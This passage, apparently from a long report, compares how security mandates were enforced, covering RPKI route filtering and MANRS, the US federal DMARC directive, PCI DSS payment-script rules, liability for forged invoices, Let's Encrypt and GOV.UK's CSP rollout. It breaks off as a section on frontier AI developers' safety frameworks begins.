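Other large carriers joined over the following years without a common deadline. Sparkle, a global carrier based in Italy, started rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, seven years after AT&T. Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada had already done so, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*.

### Protection for networks that do nothing

Small networks buy their connections from larger ones. If the larger network drops an invalid route, it doesn't pass the route on, so the small network is protected even if it does no filtering itself. Filtering by the largest carriers is therefore the most effective way to keep invalid routes from spreading worldwide, as *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) found.

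*RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) measured how many networks depend on this indirect protection. Chung's team announced a block of its own addresses and ran the public store that held the signed records for it. This let the team give one carrier's validation software a record that made the team's route invalid, while everyone else received a correct record. Networks that stopped answering were behind a filter. If many stopped at the same moment, they were probably relying on the same carrier. Comcast's filter, for instance, cut off 94 networks at once.

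Of the 21,827 networks measured, 2,942 (13 per cent) were protected. Only 1,127 of those did their own filtering. The other 1,815, more than three fifths of the protected networks, were protected by someone else's filtering.

Thirteen per cent is half of APNIC's figure, probably in part because Chung counts every network equally, whether it is a village provider or a national carrier. Measurements of how far invalid routes spread are more favourable. Kentik found that these routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* also shows that test routes that researchers had deliberately made invalid have reached fewer and fewer networks over time.

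A network can also filter correctly and still send its traffic to the wrong place. Suppose a regional provider rejects the attacker's route for 256 addresses and keeps the hosting company's valid route for all 1,024. It then hands the traffic to a larger carrier that has accepted the attacker's route, which is more specific, so the carrier sends the furniture maker's customers to the attacker's server. The regional provider can't see this in its own routing tables.

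Tian and colleagues traced where traffic went, running 169.5 million traces between April and July 2026 from 1,811 networks toward 2,764 blocks of IPv6 addresses with invalid announcements. Fewer than 10 per cent of traces went only toward the invalid origin when an acceptable alternative route existed, compared with about a quarter when there was no alternative.

Most naturally occurring invalid routes are mistakes, so these figures don't show how many networks would follow a real hijack. Carriers may also be making exceptions for harmless mistakes. Among blocks without an alternative route, those with a recognisable operational explanation were reachable from many more networks than the rest. Tian and colleagues suggest that carriers keep some of these routes to preserve connections, which would be sensible if the carriers can tell a mistake from an attack.

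Even with complete filtering, an attacker could still falsely claim to be a step on the way to the rightful holder, because the check covers only the network at the end of the route. A newer type of signed record lists a network's legitimate providers and helps expose such claims. About 0.5 per cent of networks had published one by early 2026, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

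### MANRS and peer pressure

Carriers had some help in acting together from Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), a voluntary programme founded by a group of operators in 2014 and hosted by the non-profit Internet Society. Members that run networks must check their customers' route announcements and register their own routes. The programme recommends, but does not require, that they block traffic with forged source addresses.

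*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) found that in May 2022 more than 83 per cent of member networks met the filtering requirement and over 95 per cent met the registration requirement. The filtering requirement is looser than a promise to drop every invalid route, since it mainly covers what members accept from their customers. By November, 85 per cent of members met both requirements (Du, 2023, *Studying Conformance of MANRS Members*).

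MANRS members did better than other networks, but careful operators may be more likely to join. More than half of IPv6 address space had valid records in 2022, but MANRS (2023) acknowledged that it could not claim this as a direct result of the programme.

The programme recommends, but does not require, that members block forged source addresses. An earlier study by Luckie and colleagues, which Du and colleagues cite, found no evidence that members were more likely than other networks to do this properly. Members thus did what the programme required but showed no lead on what it recommended. This fits the pattern of the mail providers' rules, although self-selection could explain part of it here too, since operators may join a programme whose requirements they already meet.

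MANRS puts little formal pressure on its members. In 2019 the Internet Society launched a public statistics site, which The Register's *Mind your MANRS* (2019) presented as naming and shaming. Du and colleagues describe a milder system, in which the public sees aggregated statistics and each operator receives its own results privately. In 2022 the programme began exploring a second tier with stricter requirements and audits, in the hope that customers would demand it (Internet Society, *MANRS Community Report 2022*).

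### One gatekeeper or many

Google could act alone because a sender has no other way to reach a Gmail user, although Yahoo's matching announcement made it harder for senders to dismiss the rules as one company's whim. A carrier, however, can't force a distant network to correct its records. If AT&T drops an invalid route, the network that announced it may lose only the small part of its traffic that comes from AT&T's customers.

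Carriers benefit more than mail providers do from each other's decisions to filter. Each additional carrier that filters gives the holder of a misconfigured address block another reason to fix it. Once the holder does, the next carrier has one fewer legitimate route to lose by filtering. Because filtering becomes less disruptive as it spreads, Ozment and Schechter's adoption threshold describes route filtering better than it describes DMARC enforcement.

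Both Google and AT&T started where enforcement was least likely to upset paying customers. Google's bulk rules exempt mail sent to Workspace accounts, and AT&T at first kept accepting invalid routes from its own customers. Neither company gave this as its reason. Google could apply its rules much more widely by dropping the exemption. In Berezin's data, Google Workspace receives mail for 21.8 per cent of popular domains that accept email, and Microsoft's business service receives it for another 16.8 per cent.

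Signed routing records also help the carriers because they have no monitor-only setting. A domain owner can satisfy Gmail's requirement for a DMARC record with one that requests no action, but once a network signs a routing record, every carrier that filters will act on it. A mistake can therefore take a network offline, as happened to all of North Korea when it made an error while signing its four IPv4 routes.

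## Government orders, payment-card rules and liability

Google and Yahoo accept p=none, but the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to move on to p=reject. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the order, Binding Operational Directive 18-01 on email and web security, on 16 October 2017.

| Time after the order | What each agency had to do about email forgery |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Send DHS a plan and start carrying it out |
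| 60 days, then every 30 days | Report progress until the plan was complete |
| 90 days | Publish SPF and DMARC records for its main domains, with at least p=none and an address for reports |
| One year | Set p=reject for its main domains and every host that sends mail |

The agencies went through the monitoring phase that the DMARC standard recommends, but with an end date. *BOD 18-01*, which contains the order and guidance from CISA, the DHS agency that oversees it, calls p=none a temporary setting that is "only meaningful when coupled with reporting". A p=none record without reporting, like the 90,746 that Berezin found, would have failed even the 90-day requirement.

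Agencies also had to send copies of their DMARC reports to DHS, which scanned their domains to check progress. The order set no fine for missing a deadline, but a late agency had to keep reporting to DHS every 30 days until it finished.

### Three counts at the deadline

Three companies that sell DMARC services counted the results in October 2018. Agari's figures appear in Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). Proofpoint published its figures in *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018), and Valimail in a report (2018).

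| Count | Domains examined | With a DMARC record a year earlier | With a DMARC record | Meeting the final requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valimail, 9 October | 1,315 | 18.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Agari, 15 October | 1,144 | about 18% | 85% | 74% |
| Proofpoint, 16 October | 1,311 | 20% | 74% | 60.5% |

Valimail published a week before the deadline, so it missed any agency that finished after that. Proofpoint also checked for SPF, which the order required. Agari's list had about 170 fewer domains than the others, which probably raised its percentages if the missing domains were mostly unused.

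SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) reported the three counts together and led with the failures. Agari called the same result the fastest adoption of DMARC by any sector. Both descriptions are fair, but the change in one year was very large. Before the order, Valimail had found that only 4 per cent of federal domains rejected forged mail.

Unlike most counts, Proofpoint's figures also show domains leaving monitor-only mode. In January 2018, at the 90-day deadline, 37 per cent of federal domains were monitor-only (p=none) and about 15 per cent were at p=reject. By October, 10.9 per cent were at p=none and 62 per cent were at p=reject. If the list of domains stayed roughly the same, at least 70 per cent of those at p=none in January had left that setting within nine months.

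According to Proofpoint, many agencies had not planned or budgeted for this work when the order arrived. The share that hired an outside DMARC provider rose from 7 to 21 per cent between January and October.

### Domains with no mail to lose

Much of the early compliance was easy. Valimail found that 63 per cent of the complying domains weren't used for email, so their owners could publish p=reject on the first day without blocking newsletters or invoices.

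Most of the domains that fell behind were active senders. Agari counted 278 with no DMARC record or a policy of p=none, and only 28 of these sent no mail. If Valimail's figure of 63 per cent sending no mail also held for Agari's 851 domains at p=reject, about 315 domains that sent mail were enforcing and 250 were not. The enforcement rate among domains that sent mail, where enforcement takes real work, would then have been about 56 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for all domains. This is a rough estimate because it combines two companies' data.

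The 74 per cent figure is also a little unfair to the agencies, because some of the 278 domains probably did not have to comply. The directive exempted national security systems and certain systems run by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agari's list included 65 domains belonging to these bodies, and excluding them raises the share at p=reject from 74 to 79 per cent.

Those 65 domains make a useful comparison group. None was at p=reject, and 61 had no DMARC record. Valimail also found no military domain enforcing DMARC. Defence and intelligence bodies have their own networks and priorities, so they may have differed from civilian agencies in other ways. But most large companies weren't enforcing DMARC either, as Valimail had reported earlier in 2018 that 93 per cent of the Fortune 500 could not prevent forgery of their own domains. The rise among civilian agencies is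 therefore hard to explain without the order.

Agencies kept moving domains to p=reject after the deadline. By May 2019, 92 per cent of the domains in DHS's scans were at p=reject, according to *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The scans seem to include subdomains, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with Agari's. Still, nearly all the domains not yet at p=reject in October 2018 sent mail, so many of their owners must have made the difficult repairs in the following months.

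These counts don't measure how much legitimate mail the agencies lost. Herr and Levine now advise against p=reject for domains whose employees post to mailing lists, but the order applied it to those domains too. GAO reports that many agencies struggled with DMARC's complexity, but it doesn't mention complaints about lost mail.

### What GAO found in five directives

GAO compared Directive 18-01 with four other directives. DHS could check two of the five by scanning agencies' systems from outside, and it sent 99 agencies weekly results. For the other three, it relied on the agencies' own reports.

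The other scanned directive, from 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in systems connected to the internet, where before they had no such time limit. They fixed 58 per cent of the flaws in time in the first year and 87 per cent in the second. The median time to fix a flaw fell from 16 days to 6. DHS attributed the improvement partly to its clear expectations and deadlines. In the fourth year the share fixed in time fell to 61 per cent, which DHS attributed to a 35-day government shutdown that sent many of the responsible staff home.

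Self-reporting worked less well for a 2016 directive on vulnerable network equipment. Agencies had 45 days to secure it, but DHS did not report the work complete until two years later. Even then, two of the 12 agencies that GAO examined could not show that they had met the requirements.

Agencies did comply quickly with another self-reported directive, which required them to remove software made by the Russian company Kaspersky, but ten of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample had found none to remove. The tasks differed so much in difficulty that GAO's comparison can't isolate the effect of scanning. The comparison still shows why DHS shouldn't treat an agency's own report as proof of compliance, and GAO recommended that DHS verify a selection of these reports.

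Directive 18-01 also looks much less successful when judged by full compliance. In May 2019, between 83 and 99 per cent of domains or web hosts met each of its email and web requirements, but only six of 83 agencies met all the requirements on every domain and host. The number was also six in October 2018, but three agencies had since reached full compliance and three had dropped out. An agency can fall out of compliance by setting up a new website without the required settings.

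Suppliers caused some of the failures. More than 50 agencies used email providers that didn't let them turn off an outdated encryption method the directive prohibited. DHS granted a temporary exception in September 2018, seven months after the deadline for that requirement. Officials at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, told GAO that DHS had not consulted them about suppliers before issuing the directive.

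DHS still uses this kind of order. In June, CISA (2026) announced a directive that requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer less serious ones.

The mail providers' sender rules had a different result. After 2024 the number of DMARC records rose quickly, but the share at enforcement did not. DHS and the mail providers both began by requiring a record, but only DHS set a date for p=reject. DHS also had advantages that Google lacks. The agencies belong to the same government, they own only about 1,300 domains, and DHS could ask each of them for a plan. Google can't review plans from millions of senders, although it could check their published policies automatically.

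### Card-industry rules on payment-page scripts

The payment-card industry regulates private companies through contracts. Its main security standard, PCI DSS, comes from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card brands set up. On 31 March 2025, two of the standard's rules took effect against skimming, in which an injected script copies card numbers as customers type them. Report URI's *PCI DSS Compliance* names British Airways and Ticketmaster as the best-known victims. The Council published both rules in 2022, so merchants had three years to prepare.

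Under Requirement 6.4.3, a merchant must have methods to confirm that each script on a payment page is authorised and has not been tampered with. It must also keep a list of the scripts with a written reason for each. Requirement 11.6.1 calls for a system that alerts staff to unauthorised changes in the scripts or in security headers such as CSP. The system must run at least weekly, or at another interval the merchant has justified in a risk analysis.

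PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) explains which parts of this work CSP can do.

| Task | What CSP can contribute |
|---|---|
| Authorise each script | Limits the sources that scripts can come from |
| Assure each script's integrity | Can approve only scripts that match a stored fingerprint |
| List the scripts and the reasons for them | Helps with the list, but a person must supply the reasons |
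| Alert staff to suspicious scripts | Reports scripts that violate the policy |
| Alert staff to changed security headers | Nothing |

The guidance is inconsistent about using CSP for the first task, authorising scripts. Its summary of suitable controls omits CSP, but its longer section describes CSP as potentially quite effective. The payment company Adyen recommends CSP for this purpose.

CSP can miss an attack that comes through an approved supplier. Suppose the furniture maker's payment page loads a chat window from a supplier on its approved list. If an attacker alters the supplier's script, the browser will still run it because it comes from an approved source, and CSP will report nothing unless the script contacts an address outside the policy. A stored fingerprint would expose the change, but it would also break the page whenever the supplier updated the chat window, until somebody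 approved the new version.

### Can a merchant pass by monitoring alone?

Monitoring is enough for Requirement 11.6.1. The Council's guidance accepts a system that alerts staff without blocking anything, and advises merchants to respond quickly.

Requirement 6.4.3 is less clear. It doesn't tell merchants to block unauthorised scripts, and the guidance lets them authorise a script as soon as possible after it changes. But merchants that choose to design their own method must meet the Council's stricter objective that unauthorised code "cannot be executed on the payment page". A report-only policy can't meet it. A merchant that follows the ordinary wording could probably pass with monitoring and prompt reviews, if its assessor agrees.

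A weekly check can leave a long gap. Suppose the furniture maker takes 100 card payments a day and checks its page every Monday. A script injected just after one check could copy 700 cards before the next. An enforced CSP would stop the script from loading if it came from an unlisted source. (The number of payments is invented.)

Even so, the monitoring in these rules is more demanding than a DMARC mandate that accepts p=none, which a company can satisfy by adding one line to a file and forgetting about it. The alerts must go to staff, and the merchant is expected to define who is responsible for them.

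### Who makes merchants comply

The Council writes the standard, but the card brands enforce it through acquirers, the banks that process merchants' card payments. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires acquirers to make sure that their merchants comply, and acquirers pass the obligation on in their contracts with merchants.

Large merchants face the most checking. A merchant with more than six million Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year needs an annual assessment by an approved assessor. Those with one to six million complete a questionnaire, sometimes with an assessor's help. Acquirers report on both groups to Mastercard twice a year. Smaller merchants must also comply, but they don't have to prove it to Mastercard. For the smallest, with no more than 20,000 online transactions a year, the questionnaire is normally optional under Mastercard's rules.

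If a merchant loses card data in a breach, Mastercard can move it into the most closely checked group. It may also reduce or cancel certain charges after a breach if the acquirer has followed Mastercard's programme, which gives the acquirer a financial reason to check its merchants beforehand.

The Council weakened the script rules for many merchants. On 30 January 2025, two months before the rules took effect, it removed both rules from the questionnaire for merchants that leave all handling of card data to approved companies. Malone (2025), in *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A*, attributed the change to feedback that the rules were complex to implement. These merchants must now confirm that their site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts".

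The PCI Security Standards Council's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* describes two ways they can do this. They can use protections like those in the two rules, or get their payment company to confirm that its product protects the page when they install it as instructed. The furniture maker's shop embeds a payment company's form, so it could choose the second way and do little else. This has some of the efficiency of certificate logging, where one company does the work for thousands of site owners, but the payment company may know nothing about the chat window on the same page.

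In May 2025, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Update to FAQ 1331* gave larger merchants more flexibility too. It let a merchant and its assessor agree to apply only the requirements in a questionnaire, which could leave out the script rules. According to Reflectiz's *PCI Council Revises FAQ 1331*, a later revision requires merchants to always consult their acquirer or card brand also. Reflectiz sells website monitoring and gains from stricter rules, but the revision returns part of the decision to the companies that enforce the standard.

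### Who pays for a forged invoice

Suppose a furniture maker delivers a table, and the customer pays a false invoice that appears to come from the maker's address, accounts@example.com. The maker still wants its money. The customer may argue that the maker should bear the loss because its DMARC policy was p=none.

Courts have given this kind of argument little support, though few published cases test it directly. *Business Email Compromise Fraud*, by Harrison and Marshall, reports that American courts are split on who bears the loss from fraudulent payment emails. In a California appeal described by the law firm Proskauer, the court asked which party was in the best position to prevent the fraud. Courts that take this approach consider how well each side secured its computers and whether either overlooked warning signs such as a suspicious address. A customer can often prevent the loss by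 phoning the supplier on a number it already has, so a supplier's weak DMARC policy may not decide the case.

A Canadian case described by BLG (2025) shows how hard negligence is to prove. Nobody produced evidence of how the fraud began, so the court couldn't decide whether the supplier's negligence had caused it. The court did find that the paying company should have noticed warning signs, including spelling mistakes and instructions to pay a Canadian business through banks in Hong Kong and Chicago. DMARC reports might help in such a dispute because they list the machines that sent mail in the supplier's name.

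In the Australian case Mobius v Inoteq, a fraudster got into the email account of Mobius, a supplier, and sent a false invoice. Mobius had protected the account with only a password, which fell short of the best practice an expert described to the court (Hall & Wilcox's *Cyber scammed*). Inoteq, the customer, relied on a contract that made Mobius cover losses connected with its services. The court rejected this argument because it considered email security a matter of Mobius's "own internal management" (Kennedys' *Liability for bank payment fraud*). It also found that Mobius owed Inoteq no duty of care on those facts. A&O Shearman's *Business email compromise and invoice fraud* notes that another court could still find such a duty in different circumstances.

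DMARC would not have helped Inoteq, because mail sent from a hacked account passes its checks. Criminals can also register a similar-looking domain and correctly authenticate the mail they send from it. A customer who blames the supplier's p=none policy therefore has to show that the fraudster forged the supplier's exact domain, and that the customer's own mail provider would have honoured p=reject.

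The closest a court came to penalising missing email authentication was a January 2023 ruling in South Africa, which the Supreme Court of Appeal overturned in 2024. The judge had held the law firm ENS liable to Judith Hawarden, a property buyer who had sent her payment to a fraudster's account. ENS was acting for the seller, so she was not its client. *Beware the danger of your business emails being compromised* (Myburgh, 2023) reports that expert witnesses described SPF, DKIM and DMARC as readily available tools that ENS had not used, and put the cost of the available protections at 2,000 to 8,000 rand a month.

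None of these rulings establishes that staying in monitor-only mode is negligent. They come from only four countries, and two were decided on other security failures or a lack of evidence.

### Fines and insurance

In 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined British Airways £20 million and Ticketmaster £1.25 million over payment-page skimming. Attackers had reached Ticketmaster's customers through another company's chatbot on its payment page, much like the furniture maker's chat window. The regulator applied general data-protection law, which requires appropriate security but doesn't mention CSP. The fines show that a merchant can be responsible for a supplier's script, but they don't settle whether a report-only policy would be an adequate defence.

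There is even less evidence about insurers. An insurer could charge more for a policy, or dispute a claim, because a company had not enforced DMARC or CSP. Outsiders can rarely tell how often this happens, because insurers and their customers settle most of these matters privately.

Even modest liability could make a difference to the furniture maker. In the earlier example, its customers and their banks bore $15,000 of fraud a month and the company $5,000. If courts made the company pay a tenth of the others' losses, its share would rise to $6,500. The $30,000 repair would then pay for itself in five months instead of almost seven. To make enforcement worthwhile without any repair, courts would have to shift more than a third of those losses to the company. A manager can include liability in this calculation only if the outcome is reasonably predictable, and the cases so far provide very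 little basis for predicting it.

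## Tools and defaults that lower the cost of enforcing

Courts and regulators can make it more expensive for an operator to stay in monitor-only mode, and software can make it easier to switch to enforcement by showing what would break or by making the repairs. The biggest success of this kind is in HTTPS, where a non-profit certificate authority issues free certificates and programs install them.

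### Let's Encrypt and ACME

*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate. The administrator also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, edit the server's settings, and repeat these steps when the certificate expired. Owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse before renewing them.

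Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and no employee takes part in issuing them. (Nine of the paper's twelve authors belonged to the team that started it.) The owner's web server requests a certificate through a protocol called ACME, short for Automatic Certificate Management Environment. For the furniture maker's shop, the exchange would go like this:

1. A program on the shop's server creates an account key and asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for shop.example.com.
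2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token. The program puts a file containing the token and a fingerprint of its account key at an agreed address on the shop's website.
3. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the contents are right, whoever holds the account key can also change what the website serves.
4. The program sends the public key it wants certified, and Let's Encrypt returns a signed certificate.
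5. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

An owner can also publish the token in the DNS. Over 90 days in 2019, 86 per cent of successful checks used a file on the website and 13 per cent used the DNS.

The check proves only that someone controls a domain, so a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a similar-looking name. An attacker who diverts internet routes could also intercept the request for the file and pass the check for someone else's site. Aas and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved.

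Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, partly to push administrators to automate renewal, since few people want to renew by hand every quarter. The automation seems to work, because only 2.9 per cent of renewals happen after the old certificate has expired.

*A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 2019) tested how much automation helps 31 computer science students set up HTTPS. Each student tried it once by hand and once with Certbot, a program that requests and installs Let's Encrypt certificates. Twenty-eight succeeded with Certbot, including all 16 who succeeded by hand. For those 16, the median time was 65 minutes by hand and 18 minutes with Certbot.

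Most of the students who failed at manual setup struggled with the web server's configuration files, and few struggled with the security steps. Certbot handled those files for them. But three of the 16 students ended up with a certificate that didn't match their site's address because they followed Certbot's instructions, which didn't cover the "www" version of the address.

### How much of the rise in HTTPS came from free certificates

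Many website owners never ran Certbot, because their hosting company set up HTTPS for them. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) found that by September 2016, the blogging service WordPress.com, the French host OVH and the shop platform Shopify together accounted for 47 per cent of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. About 98 per cent of the domains were outside the million most popular, where owners had been least likely to pay for a certificate.

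Many domains that obtain a certificate do not use it. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54 per cent of domains used the Let's Encrypt certificates they had obtained. Aertsen and colleagues put the share at 63 per cent or more in a sample of 25,000 addresses, and another 11 per cent used a certificate from a different authority.

ISRG (2025), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that HTTPS rose from below 30 per cent of connections worldwide to about 80 per cent in roughly five years, and has stayed there since. Judging by 2019 data, Let's Encrypt certificates directly explain only a small part of that rise. About 35 per cent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular used them, but they protected only 3.6 per cent of new encrypted connections made by people testing the next version of Firefox, because the busiest sites got their certificates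 elsewhere. Even if every site using Let's Encrypt would otherwise have stayed on HTTP, the direct effect on visits would have been a few percentage points.

Let's Encrypt's effect on the number of encrypted sites was much larger. By January 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other authorities combined, and most of the sites using them were new to HTTPS. Among long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt, however, 75 per cent had previously had HTTPS from another authority. Free certificates probably also made browser pressure easier to defend, since a village shop whose website Google labelled "Not secure" could fix the problem for free. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, claims a leading role for Let's Encrypt but not all the credit, which seems about right.

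### From lists of sites to one-time tokens

CSP required site owners to list every source of scripts and keep the list correct, a problem that free certificates could not solve. Long lists also protected sites poorly. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined policies on about 1.7 million hosts and found that an attacker could bypass 94.72 per cent of the distinct policies. *We Broke all CSPs and You Won't Believe What Happened Next!* (HITB, 2017), a summary of a talk by the same team, reports that an attacker could use the list itself to bypass 75.81 per cent of all policies. A permitted site may host thousands of files, and the attacker needs only one that can be made to run other code.

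Lists also go out of date. In a study by Roth and colleagues, more than 13 per cent of the sites that tried to control scripts had permitted a domain that had expired, contained an obvious typo or pointed to a private address. Anyone could register an expired domain and serve scripts from it.

The second version of CSP let site owners approve individual scripts by hash or by nonce. A hash is a fingerprint of the script's exact text. A nonce is a value the server changes every time it sends the page, so an attacker can't guess it and attach it to an injected script.

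Even with nonces, scripts that load other scripts remained a problem. In *Content Security Policy*, Stock and Steffens (2021) describe a page that has one script written directly into it and an advertising script from ad.com that loads another script from company.com.

| Method | Policy | What the site's owner has to track |
|---|---|---|
| List | `script-src https://ad.com https://company.com 'unsafe-inline'` | Both companies, and any others the advertiser brings in |
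| Nonce | `script-src https://company.com 'nonce-d90e...'` | Its own scripts, and the companies the advertiser brings in |
| Nonce with strict-dynamic | `script-src 'nonce-d90e...' 'strict-dynamic'` | Its own scripts |

Under `strict-dynamic`, which browsers have supported since 2016, a script with a valid nonce can load other scripts, and the browser trusts those too. If the advertiser switches from company.com to another partner, the page keeps working without the owner editing anything.

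Weichselbaum's team at Google, which proposed the setting, called the new method "radically easier to deploy". It is easier because it requires less of the owner's suppliers. If an attacker alters the script behind the furniture maker's chat window, `strict-dynamic` lets that script load more code from anywhere, where a list might have blocked it. For a page that takes card numbers, the list may be worth the extra work. Scripts attached to buttons and links are also still a problem.

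### GOV.UK's long road to enforcement

GOV.UK, the British government's main website, published most of the records of its CSP rollout. *Experimenting with Content Security Policy on GOV.UK* (2015) describes how a developer tried a report-only policy on a preview copy of the homepage in February 2015. The policy had to include `unsafe-inline` because the page contained a short inline script, and most browsers couldn't yet approve inline scripts by their hashes.

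A later decision record, *RFC 98*, discusses where to set the policy. Adding it once, at the network that delivers all of GOV.UK's pages, would have been quick and covered everything. The team instead chose to set it separately in each of about 15 applications. This was slower, but a mistake would break one service at a time, and developers would see the policy working on their own computers before release. The team accepted less consistency and completeness in exchange for "safety and incremental rollout".

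For some time the shared policy still allowed all inline scripts. According to a comment in an early version of the code, *Module: GovukContentSecurityPolicy*, the team had to document every inline script it used and find a better way to filter out junk reports before it could remove that permission.

Many of the junk reports came from visitors' browser extensions. If a visitor has installed a shopping assistant that inserts its own script into every page, the browser reports a violation on GOV.UK, although nothing is wrong with the site. The team couldn't fix these extensions, so it filtered out reports from the most prolific ones. It stored the remaining reports for 30 days in a database that developers had to query by hand.

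Report URI's *GOV.UK ran CSP in report-only for years* collects similar complaints from Twitter, GitHub and Dropbox. Report URI has a commercial interest here because it sells a filtering service, but Discourse, which makes forum software, had the same problem. Discourse's *Mitigate XSS Attacks with Content Security Policy* explains that the company turned violation reports off by default because the vast majority were false positives.

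GOV.UK's main public applications began enforcing their Content Security Policy in summer 2023, after "a number of years running in report-only mode", according to the developer manual, *Content Security Policy on GOV.UK*. One application, Whitehall, was left out because the team was about to retire the part that displayed its pages. A later version of the shared code creates a nonce for every request and no longer permits unapproved inline scripts. It still lists Google Analytics and YouTube by name and doesn't use `strict-dynamic`.

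The nonce met the first condition, since an inline script now runs only if a developer has marked it. The second was apparently never met. The manual still describes many false positives and says the team is expected to drop reporting once the policy is enforced, though Report URI found a reporting address in the live header. GOV.UK enforced its policy without ever getting clean reports, so an operator who is waiting for clean reports may never get them.

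### Why DMARC lost its percentage setting

GOV.UK could introduce its policy one application at a time because it ran the applications. DMARC's percentage setting, `pct`, was supposed to give domain owners similar control, but it depended on other people's mail servers, which applied it reliably only at 0 and 100. Herr and Levine report in an appendix that the errors at other values varied widely between software packages. So if the furniture maker set `pct` to 5 and lost few messages, it still couldn't predict what would happen at 50.

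The value 0 had an unplanned use. A domain owner who set p=quarantine and `pct=0` was asking receivers to quarantine none of the domain's failing mail, but some mailing lists and mail providers responded to the 0 by rewriting the From line, as they would for a domain that enforced. The owner could then compare reports from before and after the change.

Suppose the furniture maker's reports at p=none show 900 failing messages a month from mailing lists. It publishes the new setting, and the number falls to 100. The other 800 have dropped out of its reports because the lists now put their own address in the From line, and enforcement won't harm them. The 100 that remain come from lists that don't rewrite, and the company can decide whether it is prepared to lose them. (These numbers are invented.)

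Herr and Levine kept this function and dropped the rest. The new test flag, `t=y`, does what `pct=0` did, and `t=n` does what `pct=100` did:

`v=DMARC1; p=quarantine; rua=mailto:dmarc-reports@example.com; t=y`

The reliability of partial enforcement depends on who applies it. An operator can divide a rollout by application, subdomain or department and know exactly what it has switched on. If it asks thousands of independent receivers to enforce on a random 5% of its mail, each receiver has to write extra code for the operator's benefit. The new flag still has some of this problem, because a receiver with older software may not recognise it and may quarantine the mail anyway.

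The flag has no end date, so domain owners can stall at this stage too. Any survey based only on the policy will count a domain with the record above as enforcing, even though its owner has asked receivers not to act on that policy.

### Are better tools enough?

The share of domains enforcing DMARC has barely moved since 2023, even though companies have sold report processing for years. This suggests that the difficulty of reading reports is not the main obstacle to enforcement.

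The tools may still have helped many of the owners who moved to enforcement. But a report processor can't help owners who never asked for reports, and someone still has to persuade the marketing department to change its newsletter. A manager who has never looked at the reports won't know that halving the furniture maker's $30,000 repair bill would cut the payback time from almost seven months to just over three.

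American federal agencies, which had a deadline, mostly managed without an outside DMARC provider. However, many of their domains sent no mail, and some agencies probably built their own tools.

Let's Encrypt did more than report. Its certificates reached millions of sites because hosting companies turned HTTPS on for customers who hadn't asked for it. What matters is what happens to an operator who does nothing:

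| Tool or default | Result if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|
| DMARC report processor | Domain stays at p=none |
| CSP in report-only mode | Browser keeps running unapproved scripts |
| Host with built-in Let's Encrypt | Site gets HTTPS and keeps it |
| GOV.UK's shared code, once added to an application | Browser blocks unapproved scripts |

The last row comes from *Repository: govuk_app_config*, the guide to GOV.UK's shared code. An application that uses the code enforces the policy by default, and developers have to set a variable to make it report-only.

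In 2016, Shopify's customers had both kinds of default, and most probably noticed neither. Thousands of shops had a report-only CSP that came with the software and blocked nothing. Shopify was also giving its customers Let's Encrypt certificates, which let their visitors connect securely.

An enforcing default is only safe if whoever sets it can tell what it will break. A hosting company runs the web server, so it can install a certificate and check that the site still loads. The makers of the survey software KoboToolbox had less control over how people used their product, so they left CSP off by default to avoid breaking existing installations, according to their *Notice about new Content Security Policy headers*. DMARC is harder still, because the company that hosts the furniture maker's domain doesn't know who sends the furniture maker's newsletter. If it switched every customer to p=reject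 overnight, it would repeat Yahoo's 2014 experience on a larger scale.

New domains don't have this problem, because they have no existing mail to lose. A registrar could set each new domain to p=reject by default and let the owner change it. When the owner later hired a newsletter supplier, the first test message would fail while somebody was watching, and the owner would have one sender to fix instead of a dozen. This default wouldn't help the half million domains already at p=none, whose owners would still have to find their forgotten senders.

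## What AI safety frameworks measure and what they promise to enforce

A domain owner who publishes p=reject depends on other people's mail servers to refuse forged messages, but a frontier AI developer carries out its own safety framework. It tests its models, decides whether one has crossed a capability threshold, and applies the consequence it has pledged, though it can also change the pledge.

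Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to the announcement of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's is the *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework*.

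| | Anthropic, July 2026 version | OpenAI, April 2025 version | Google DeepMind, September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
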